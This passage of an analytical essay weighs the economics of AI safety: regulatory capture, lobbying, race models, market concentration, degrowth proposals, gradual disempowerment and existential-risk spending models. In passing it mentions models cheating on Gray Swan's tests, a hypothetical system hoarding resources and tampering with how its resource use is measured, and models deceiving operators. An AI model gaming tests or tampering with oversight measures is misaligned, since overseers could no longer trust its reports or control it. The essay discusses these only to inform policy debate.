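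Anthropic's response to such an amendment would be a good test of its motives. In the example above, sparing the start-up removes everything the profit-seeker gains from the law, leaving it $40 million worse off instead of $40 million better off. The careful developer would still be $20 million better off. Support for a version that spares small competitors would therefore distinguish the two developers in a way that public support for regulation does not.

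The waiting period applies to models that are significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would affect the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, first, while a follower that merely caught up might escape it. If the leaders are only a few months ahead, a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of their lead. An industry-wide limit that kept every company in its present order would suit them much better. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against the threshold than against the waiting period.

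A company's record over several years is also informative. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove provisions from an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state act before a developer had caused any harm. It now wants the federal government to have the power to block a model before it causes harm. The company may have become more worried as its models improved, or it may now be large enough to cope with a regulator that would have been a serious burden when it was small. Its private lobbying would help distinguish these explanations, especially any amendments it requests once a bill looks likely to pass.

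### Money and politics

AI companies spend more on lobbying than they used to, though lobbying is still a trivial part of their budgets. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The two companies each spent about $3 million in 2025, while Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent over $26 million.

Leading the Future, a political group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other technology investors, raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes having different AI laws in different states, and the first candidate it targeted was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the midterm campaign, so they understate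 what the two sides eventually spent.

This makes it hard to treat "the industry" as one lobby. Brockman helped fund a group that fights state-level regulation, then joined Altman in calling for shared limits on superintelligence. These positions are compatible if he wants only national or international rules, but a company can also praise a law that is unlikely to pass soon while opposing one that might.

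Employees have asked for ways to slow AI too. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to do so if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They have less to gain than their employers from keeping start-ups out, and some might prefer to work at one. Regulatory capture therefore explains their support less well, although many of them own shares.

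The White House has favoured voluntary measures. Its September accord with six companies relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* noted that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

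The chief executives' warnings have won them little support in Washington. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials had begun to see them as a serious political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but by early December they had passed no new safety law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, attributed the trouble in the Senate to disagreement about how far legislation should go. In the House, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year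 preemption of state laws* (2026).

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and the party's Senate leadership has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything the Democrats passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a bill would need substantial Republican support. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now provide it, because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

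Until then, American frontier developers answer mainly to state law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Quartz reports that Amodei regards both as early templates for further regulation. Neither law requires developers to slow down, and the penalties are small. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic on a year of revenue at that rate.

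### Would fewer developers be safer?

Competition authorities usually want more firms in a market, because customers then pay less and can leave a supplier that treats them badly. But several race models suggest that fewer AI developers would be safer. Fewer developers are also easier to supervise, and fewer pairs of rivals must trust each other. There are three such pairs among three developers and 45 among ten. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident every year, the annual chance of at least one would be 9.6% with five developers and 4% with two.

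The calculation makes concentration look safer than it is. Developers use similar methods, so their accidents may have common causes, and a merged company might run just as many risky projects as its parts did. If most businesses relied on one company's model, a single flaw could affect all of them at once, with no independent system to fall back on.

Concentration also creates a political danger. Suppose $100 million of lobbying would block a rule and save the industry $1 billion. With 50 equal firms, each would gain $20 million, so none would pay for the campaign on its own. With two equal firms, each would gain $500 million, so either would pay for all of it. A government that allowed mergers to make AI safer could find the surviving companies too powerful to regulate. If their systems became essential to the economy or to national defence, the government might not dare to shut one down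 even after a serious accident. The people who controlled the companies would also have great power over everyone else, and could abuse it even if the AI worked as they intended.

Governments can apply a common limit to many separate companies, as federal safety rules did to American airlines after deregulation, so they don't have to choose between a crowded race and a safe monopoly. But safety is harder to separate from competition in AI. An airline that obeys the safety rules can still win customers with cheaper tickets, while frontier developers compete largely by making their models more capable, which the proposed limits would slow down. A strict enough limit would push them to compete on price and reliability instead. Customers might welcome that, but today's leaders would keep their lead for longer unless the rules let followers catch up.

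## Would a different economic system make AI safer?

The rules that Amodei and Sacks argue about would leave AI in the hands of private companies competing for profit. The system claim is that no such rules can make AI safe in the long term, because the companies will get round them or use their wealth to weaken them. Its defenders want an economy organised around something other than profit and growth.

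### The economic alignment problem

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to behave as people intend. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that people must align the economy first. They work in post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to pursue wellbeing, equality and a sustainable environment instead of a larger gross domestic product (GDP).

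O'Neill and colleagues think economic growth already does harm. Humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, the estimated limits of a safe environment, yet billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. AI companies also pursue growth, in profits, data and market share. If these companies build AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, the researchers expect them to train it to pursue that goal too. A superintelligent system, one that surpasses people at almost everything, might then treat humans as resources for its own expansion.

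Some proposals for a different economic system would change both what AI systems aim for and who controls them. An AI system would "satisfice", which means meeting several thresholds at once instead of maximising any single quantity. The thresholds could come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a minimum for needs such as health and education and a ceiling for pressures such as carbon emissions. Governments would cap the resources that AI uses. Leading laboratories would become nonprofits with collective ownership, or join an international institute like the physics laboratory CERN. Countries would govern AI as a commons, a shared resource that its users manage together.

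Most of these remedies are compatible with a market economy:

| Remedy | How it might reduce the risk | Could a market economy adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Systems have less reason to seek unlimited resources | Yes, developers choose how to train their models |
| Caps on energy or computing power | Capabilities grow more slowly | Yes, many already cap carbon emissions |
| Nonprofit or public laboratories | Shareholders cannot press for speed | Yes, but the laboratories would need money from elsewhere |
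| AI as a commons | Countries can set limits together | Probably, since the main obstacle is rivalry between countries |
| Tools instead of agents | People keep making the decisions | Yes, but companies would lose profitable products |
| Giving up growth as a goal | The motive to race weakens | Only with very large changes |

Some proposals for limiting AI systems are also harder to carry out than they sound. A system told to make at least 1,000 paper clips could finish in an hour, then spend years acquiring cameras, guards and spare factories to reduce the chance that it had fallen short. Capping its use of resources would help, provided the system couldn't tamper with how that use was measured. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can write software that automatically acts on its answers.

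A cap on computing power would slow AI down without stopping it. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, or nearly fivefold growth a year. If better methods also halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, developers' effective computing power would grow almost tenfold a year without a cap and twofold with one.

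### Could competition produce a bad goal that nobody chose?

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, made a related argument that doesn't depend on what developers teach their models. Pueyo imagines that researchers have solved technical alignment and that superintelligent systems run firms in an economy with very few rules. Firms that keep more of their earnings can invest more, so they gradually make up most of the economy, whatever anyone intended. For the economy as a whole,

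retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

Competition would push down wages and dividends, but not output. Wages would fall to the minimum that workers need to survive, or to zero if machines were cheaper. Firms that paid their owners nothing would outgrow those that paid dividends. In the end, firms would produce mainly for one another. Pueyo finds some hope in this because the rich would also lose their position, which would give them a reason to support change.

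Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other pays half of its earnings to its owners and reinvests the rest. After 50 years, the second firm has 9% of their combined capital, and after 100 years less than 1%.

But the owners of the first firm can demand a dividend at any time during those decades, and a government can tax both firms. Pueyo replies that humans living off such firms would be like parasites on a more capable host, and that this arrangement would probably not last under competition. It would end only if owners and governments lost control of the firms. Pueyo thinks this could happen as markets take over more decisions and everyone comes to depend on automated systems, but it does not follow from the arithmetic of retained earnings.

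Pueyo's solution is degrowth, a planned move to a smaller economy with more sharing and democratic control. One step towards it would be a "common good balance sheet", an audited score of each firm's social and environmental performance, which could include how dangerous its software is. If customers and lenders favoured firms with good scores, careful developers would gain business, even in a market economy.

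The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a more immediate case in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), published in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Lovely describes a conflict between trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable and civil society groups whose values often clash with profit. Lovely calls this conflict "capitalism versus humanity". Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while a September 2022 estimate put the number of full-time AI safety researchers at only 400.

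Those figures suggest that the market had neglected safety, which supports the incentive claim, but they do not show that regulation would fail. One of the article's own examples suggests that regulation can work. Facial recognition looked inevitable in 2018, according to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, but many places have since banned it without giving up capitalism.

### Does a model inherit the economy's goals?

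Frontier developers reward their models for completing tasks and giving answers that people prefer, not for raising GDP. Economic pressure affects which tasks developers choose and whose preferences count. Amodei's contrast between companies that sell advertising and those that serve businesses is one example.

The link between the economic system and AI safety would be much more direct if a company rewarded an AI system for the profit it made. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a think tank, told Jacobin that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry more about a world where AI systems "explicitly trained to maximize profit" run much of the economy.

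Even then, the system might learn something else, as the cheating in Gray Swan's tests suggests. A model that cheats has learned to score well, not simply to make its developer money, since cheating puts customers off. A nonprofit laboratory using the same training methods could get the same result.

People in non-market economies have also met their targets in harmful ways. In 1959, Communist Party leaders in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple their meat deliveries to the state within a year. They met the target by buying meat from neighbouring regions and slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, and deliveries collapsed the following year. An AI system rewarded for bringing a country within the Doughnut might likewise improve the official figures without improving people's lives.

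A different economic system could give developers better goals to teach AI, but they would still need to know how to teach it those goals. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI could one day help a democratic socialist society meet people's needs without relying on prices, with citizens voting on the options it produced. That society would have to trust the AI's account of what people need and what each option would do, so it would first need to solve the technical problem of teaching AI the intended goals.

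### What if the economy no longer needs people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour.

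Governments also rely on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation, which has historically given rulers a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to consider what people wanted. Anyone who tried to keep humans in charge might lose out to rivals who didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people direct $70 of every $100 spent today, and their spending grows by 2% a year. If AI systems come to direct the other $30, and that spending grows by 20% a year, then after 20 years people will spend 49% more than they do now, but their share of total spending will have fallen from 70% to 8%.

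That could become absolute disempowerment if the two groups competed for the same land and energy. Suppose a household's income rose from $100 to $149 a day over those 20 years while food and energy prices quadrupled. The food and energy it once bought for $40 a day would cost $160, more than its whole income.

A lot depends on who owns the companies that do the other 92% of the spending. If most of the population owns shares, people can live on dividends and still influence what the companies do, but if a few founders own them, those founders gain enormous power. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI working as intended could erode liberal democracy by concentrating capital in a few hands. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough, because AI systems might make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for any owner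 to oversee.

This argument is a serious challenge to capitalism as it works now, but it also applies to socialism. A socialist government with automated factories and an automated army would not need its citizens' labour either. It might be even harder to resist, because there would be no independent owners to oppose it.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Their governments rely less on taxpayers, and many are authoritarian. Norway has remained a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in the 1960s. If AI also makes governments less dependent on their people, people would do better to secure a share of its income and control over its use while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

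### Would governments race less than companies?

The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely answers that a company profits directly from replacing workers, while a government must also think about stability and popular support. A government is also more likely to pay to reduce a risk that threatens everyone. This is plausible, and profit has probably brought advanced AI sooner than most governments would have. But fear of military defeat gives governments a reason to hurry that companies mostly lack.

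Race models do not need shareholders to produce a race. Armstrong and colleagues' formula, based on the number of teams and their enmity towards one another, applies to states as well as companies. If the maximum capability *µ* is 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 choose a safety level of

1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5.

Two states with an enmity of 1 choose the same level as the companies, since 1/(1 × 2) is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% in both cases. Merging the companies into two national projects would help only if the two governments' enmity was less than two and a half times the companies'. Tan's "suicide region" also comes from a model of two states.

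The rivalry between the United States and China fits these models. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that if America slowed down, "China or somebody else" might make faster progress, as Jacobin reported. China's government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it directs some of the investment itself. But both countries have large private AI industries, so their rivalry cannot show how two countries without a profit motive would behave.

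Nuclear weapons are better evidence, because governments ran the programmes and profit mattered little. DuPont, which built America's wartime plutonium reactors, accepted a fee of one dollar. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. The project continued anyway, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience.

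State programmes have also taken serious risks with safety:

- At Windscale in England, engineers altered a reactor's cartridges to produce more material for bombs. The reactor caught fire in October 1957, and the prime minister kept the full report on the accident secret.
- A tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Soviet Mayak plant in September 1957. The government did not admit it for three decades.
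- Before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Soviet designers had learned that inserting the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power. They did not properly warn the operators.

These accidents show that deadlines and secrecy can endanger people even when there are no shareholders, but they do not show that governments are more careless than companies. At Windscale, the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on expensive chimney filters, which caught much of the radioactive dust. The private company that owned Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had estimated in 2008 that a much larger tsunami was possible, but it had not built better defences when one struck in 2011.

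A country that gave up the race alone could also leave it to less careful rivals. That risk may be smaller if the rivals depend on the leader's research. Jacobin cites a 2023 article by Helen Toner and two other researchers, who thought an American slowdown would probably slow China too, because Chinese developers relied heavily on work published abroad. Chinese developers are now much closer to the frontier, so the effect is probably weaker.

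### Can economic growth pay for safety?

Some economists think that growth could make catastrophe less likely. In his student paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that faster growth raises the danger at first but can improve humanity's chances in the long run. The economist Philip Trammell has since helped to develop the argument.

Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. A society that stopped developing would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and catastrophe would be certain eventually. If better technology would remove the danger after 50 years, the chance of survival would be 95%. Progress at twice the speed would remove it after 25 years and raise the chance to 97.5%. In general, the chance of survival is

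*e*^(−*X*),

where *X* is the yearly risk added up over all future years. Faster progress lowers *X* by shortening the time that people spend at each dangerous stage.

Growth may also make a society more willing to pay for safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the risk. In its main example, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 65% less to them, so spending that dollar on safety is a smaller sacrifice. A richer future is also more worth protecting. In the model, the risk therefore rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich.

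In their simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Their formula implies that even with ideal policy, the yearly risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. If extra consumption kept much more of its value as people got richer, the planner would never give up enough of it for safety, and catastrophe would be certain in the end.

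The result is different if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose progress requires 100 risky experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving them all is 90%, whether they take 10 years or 50. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because safety teams cannot keep up, the chance of surviving falls to 82%. Stopping before the experiments would avoid their risk.

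In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth above a certain rate can increase total risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

These models are a good argument against stopping all progress for ever. They are a much weaker argument for letting AI companies go as fast as they like, because the main results assume that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen when safety measures improve on a fixed timetable instead. In a version of their example, the risk in year *t* is

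1% × (1 + *t*)^*k* / (1 + *t*)²,

where the top of the fraction is the level of technology and the bottom is the effect of safety measures. If *k* is 0.5, the chance of long-run survival is 98%. If *k* is 0.9, it is 90%. If *k* is 1 or more, technology outruns safety and catastrophe is certain eventually. AI could be such a case if capabilities grow faster than researchers learn to control them.

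The models also assume a single planner who chooses the best policy, but competing companies and governments do not behave like one. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one participant objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a country becomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. That is roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of global output, although they note that the estimate excludes regulation and safety work done for other reasons.

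In one economic model, a proportional fall in the planner's impatience has a similar effect on safety spending to a proportional rise in wealth. A post-growth society that cared more about the future could therefore choose strong protection without first becoming richer. It would still have to live with the risks of existing technology, and disputes might become more bitter if people could gain only at someone else's expense.

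Slowing AI does not require shrinking the rest of the economy. A contributor to the online discussion *pausing ai vs degrowth in rich countries* pointed out that the two proposals rest on different premises, and that someone can consistently support one and reject the other.

### Does private ownership spread power?

The other main defence of markets is that they spread power among many people. An engineer fired by one company for raising a safety concern can work for another, and a wealthy critic can pay for research that the government dislikes. A regulator can also punish a private company without admitting a mistake of its own. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split up the agency in 1974. A national AI project could face the same conflict of interest, with the armed forces pressing for results.

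However, ownership in the AI industry is not widely dispersed. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, and founders hold decisive votes at several of them. People who value markets because they spread power therefore have good reason to worry about this industry.

Not all critics of capitalism want the state to run everything. O'Neill and colleagues favour "polycentric" governance, an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom in which many overlapping bodies share control. They also quote Aschenbrenner, who made the pro-growth argument but finds it "insane" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. People's views on growth therefore do not determine who they think should control AI.

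### How much of the system claim survives?

Removing the profit motive would not be enough to make AI safe. States have raced each other and hidden accidents without a profit motive, and a public laboratory could still train a model that learned the wrong goal. The more careful claim that no set of rules within a market economy could make AI safe is harder to refute, but it lacks evidence. A market economy could try most of the remedies that defenders of this claim propose, and governments have barely tried them on AI.

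Defenders have a stronger case about what happens if AI replaces most human work. Most people could no longer rely on wages as their main source of income, and threatening to strike would no longer give workers leverage. Safety tests and waiting periods would not fix either problem. People would need some other claim on what the economy produces and enough political power to defend it.

Whether such an economy would still be capitalist depends partly on how capitalism is defined. If every citizen held an equal, permanent share in the AI companies, the economy would still have private firms, prices and profits, but it would also be more equal than any economy socialists have built.

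## Should economic analysis come before technical safety work?

Someone who rejects the system claim can still think that economic reform should come before engineering. People who make this priority claim often start from the idea that long-term safety is foundational. That can mean that other goods depend on safety, since nobody can enjoy good schools or clean air after a catastrophe that kills everyone. It can also mean that safety depends on something else, such as laws and markets that give developers a reason to be careful.

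The importance of AI safety does not show whether it depends more on technical work or on economic structure, so it does not settle whether economic analysis should come first.

### How much is long-term safety worth?

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same figure to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. The $100,000 does not include any value for future generations.

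People should not necessarily spend that much, because the money might remove only part of the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

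| Assumption | Recommended share of output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

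These shares look far too high, even by Jones's own rule. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. In the model, spending is a share of ten years' income, but the value of a life is a multiple of one year's income, so a life counts ten times too much.

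With consistent units, the optimal spending in the main case is zero. Spending a year's output would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would return only about 41 cents.

The right budget for reducing a risk is also smaller than the value of removing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains a result from information security that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. That limit also holds for the curve Jones uses to relate spending to risk. The removable half of a 1% risk is worth $50,000 per person, so the limit is about $18,400, or 2.2% of output a year for ten years.

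A large safety budget can make sense if the existential risk is high enough. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's assumptions about how effective the spending would be, it would lower a 1% risk by only 0.034 points, but a 5% risk by 0.17 points, which is worth twice the cost. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

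### How much risk is fast growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how high a risk of extinction a planner would accept in return for AI that does all human work and raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In their main case it loses value quickly, and the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If it loses value somewhat more slowly, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner accepts 45%.

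They also find that, even on the assumption that makes the planner more willing to gamble, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

The 0.28% figure also depends on an assumption about the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, so if they consume $47,000 a year, the threshold is $1 a year. Raising the threshold to $1,000 a year, roughly extreme poverty, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 9%. The share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 10% risk falls much less, from 87.5% to 75%. The model therefore supports paying a lot to reduce a large risk more strongly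 than it supports refusing to build AI unless it is almost perfectly safe.

Their 87.5% figure is the most the planner would pay to eliminate the risk entirely, which no one is offering to do. It cannot be used as a budget for research that might remove only a small part of the risk.

### What people spend now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to charitable funders, gives estimates of charitable spending that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Spending was much smaller a few years ago. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of $40 million from one group of donors in 2019.

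These totals leave out companies and governments, and company spending could be large. Anthropic gave 6% of its research computing to safety in one week of July 2026. The same share of its whole computing and infrastructure bill for that quarter would be about $600 million. But *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling up AI over five years. The yearly average would be nearly 800 times the charitable total for 2026.

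An extra $1 billion would cost each American about $3. At $10 million a life, it would be worth spending if it lowered each American's chance of death by one in 3.4 million. That threshold is low enough to justify trying many projects, though critics may doubt that a particular project would meet it.

In these calculations, a dollar spent campaigning for a waiting period is worth as much as a dollar spent testing models if it reduces the risk by the same amount. The calculations therefore give no reason to favour engineers over economists. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, an economic policy that would fund technical work.

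### The argument for changing incentives first

The best case for the priority claim concerns what safety depends on, and it has four steps:

1. A safety method protects people only if developers use it.
2. Whether developers use it depends on their incentives.
3. Present incentives will not make them use enough of the methods that long-term safety requires.
4. People must therefore change the incentives before they work on the methods.

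Step 1 is mostly right, but research can also help when no developer adopts it. For example, a bank could use a new method for finding software flaws to repair its own systems. Technical work can also change incentives, since a convincing demonstration that a model deceives its operators might persuade a legislature to act.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the major AI companies could add robust watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but that each fears its output would seem less natural than its rivals'. Companies therefore have a reason not to use a method that might benefit society. However, a watermark that didn't affect quality would remove much of this problem, so a method's drawbacks matter as well as the incentives around it.

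Step 3 is plausible but unproven. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who decide how much AI to install in their firms. They allow for the resources their own AI agents might divert, but treat the combined risk from all firms as given. This externality explains why owners would do too little about that risk, but it doesn't show whether the shortfall would be disastrous.

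Developers' incentives may also conflict with safety less than step 3 suggests. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers two countries that could race to build superintelligence. In the example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

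Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, and a shared world at 75. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 67.5. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 20, so rushing is better if the country has a good chance of winning. Each country then wants to do what it expects the other to do, as in some of the race models, and the two might need only a reason to trust each other, not new incentives.

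Carlsmith points out that this fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does. Better evidence about the risk could change its mind, and much of that evidence would have to come from technical research.

Step 4 does not follow even if the other three steps are true. If safety needs both good methods and good incentives, people can work on both at once. If each takes ten years, starting the technical research only after the economic reforms are complete would delay protection from year 10 to year 20.

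### Could safety research make things worse without regulation?

A more worrying argument is that safety research without regulation could do harm. Developers can ignore research that the law doesn't require them to use. Careful developers adopt the new safeguards anyway and slow down, so a careless developer that ignored the safeguards soon takes the lead.

Suppose a careful developer is one month ahead of a careless one. The leader's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful developer builds it and a 20% chance if the careless one does. Researchers then invent a safeguard that halves the careful developer's risk but takes two months to apply. If only the careful developer adopts it, that developer falls a month behind, and the risk rises from 10% to 20%. If a law makes both adopt it, the careful developer stays ahead and the risk falls to 5%.

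Safety research could put a careless developer ahead, but only if a careful developer adopts a safeguard that delays it enough to lose its lead. If engineers cut the delay to two weeks, the careful developer would keep its lead and the risk would fall to 5% without a law. A developer that foresaw the problem might also refuse the slower safeguard, in which case the research would achieve little but would not put a careless developer ahead.

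A careful developer could also test whether others will follow before giving up its lead permanently. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a company stops training more capable models, moves staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals do not pause too. This limits the loss, although a few months could still matter in a close race. Irving also warns that a conditional promise would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which they tend not to do.

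At most, the argument shows that some research needs regulation alongside it. Without the research, the careful developer would still face its original 10% risk, and lawmakers would have no safeguard to require.

### Why technical work need not wait

Technical research can reduce the conflict between safety and profit. Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example lost $60 million of profit to a rival because testing took six weeks, and researchers then found a way to finish in one week. The loss might fall to $10 million. The developer would still decline the measure, but a much weaker law or a much smaller subsidy would now be enough to persuade it.

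Regulators also cannot require companies to use a safety method that does not exist. They can forbid a company to proceed until it shows that its system is safe, and Carlsmith favours making developers meet clear standards certified by a neutral third party. If no method meets the standard, such a rule becomes a ban. A ban might be the right response to a severe danger, but it would have to last until the technical problem was solved.

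Lawmakers can, however, require companies to search for a method. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. The rule lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% when the starting risk is high, and from 25% to 14% when it is lower. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which method will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. The benefit depends on Gan's assumption that extra computing power produces useful safety knowledge, so even this economic policy depends on successful technical research.

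Urgency is another reason to start technical work now. A researcher can test a new monitoring system this month without waiting for an election or a treaty. But if the technical problem can't be solved in time even with more researchers, urgency favours slowing AI development. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and a solution would take five. If doubling the number of researchers cut that to four, the solution would still arrive too late, while delaying dangerous AI by two years would allow just enough time. If the solution would take three and a half years and doubling the number of researchers cut that to under three, the extra researchers would be enough.

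People also should not assume that politics is hopeless. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* objects that people in AI safety meet enormous technical challenges with enthusiasm but tend to dismiss the idea of slowing AI without much thought. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that political groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future, their well-funded opponent, had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

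Political reform may not need to wait for a complete economic analysis either. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. Grace expects society would eventually restart development if it stopped unnecessarily. That makes an imperfect rule this year more attractive than a carefully designed one in five years, though a badly designed rule could put careless developers ahead.

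### Where should the next dollar or researcher go?

Two things can be equally necessary without deserving equal amounts of new money. Suppose safety requires both a working method and its widespread use, and that the two are independent. If *M* is the chance that researchers find a method in time and *A* is the chance that developers would then use it, the chance of success is

*M* × *A*.

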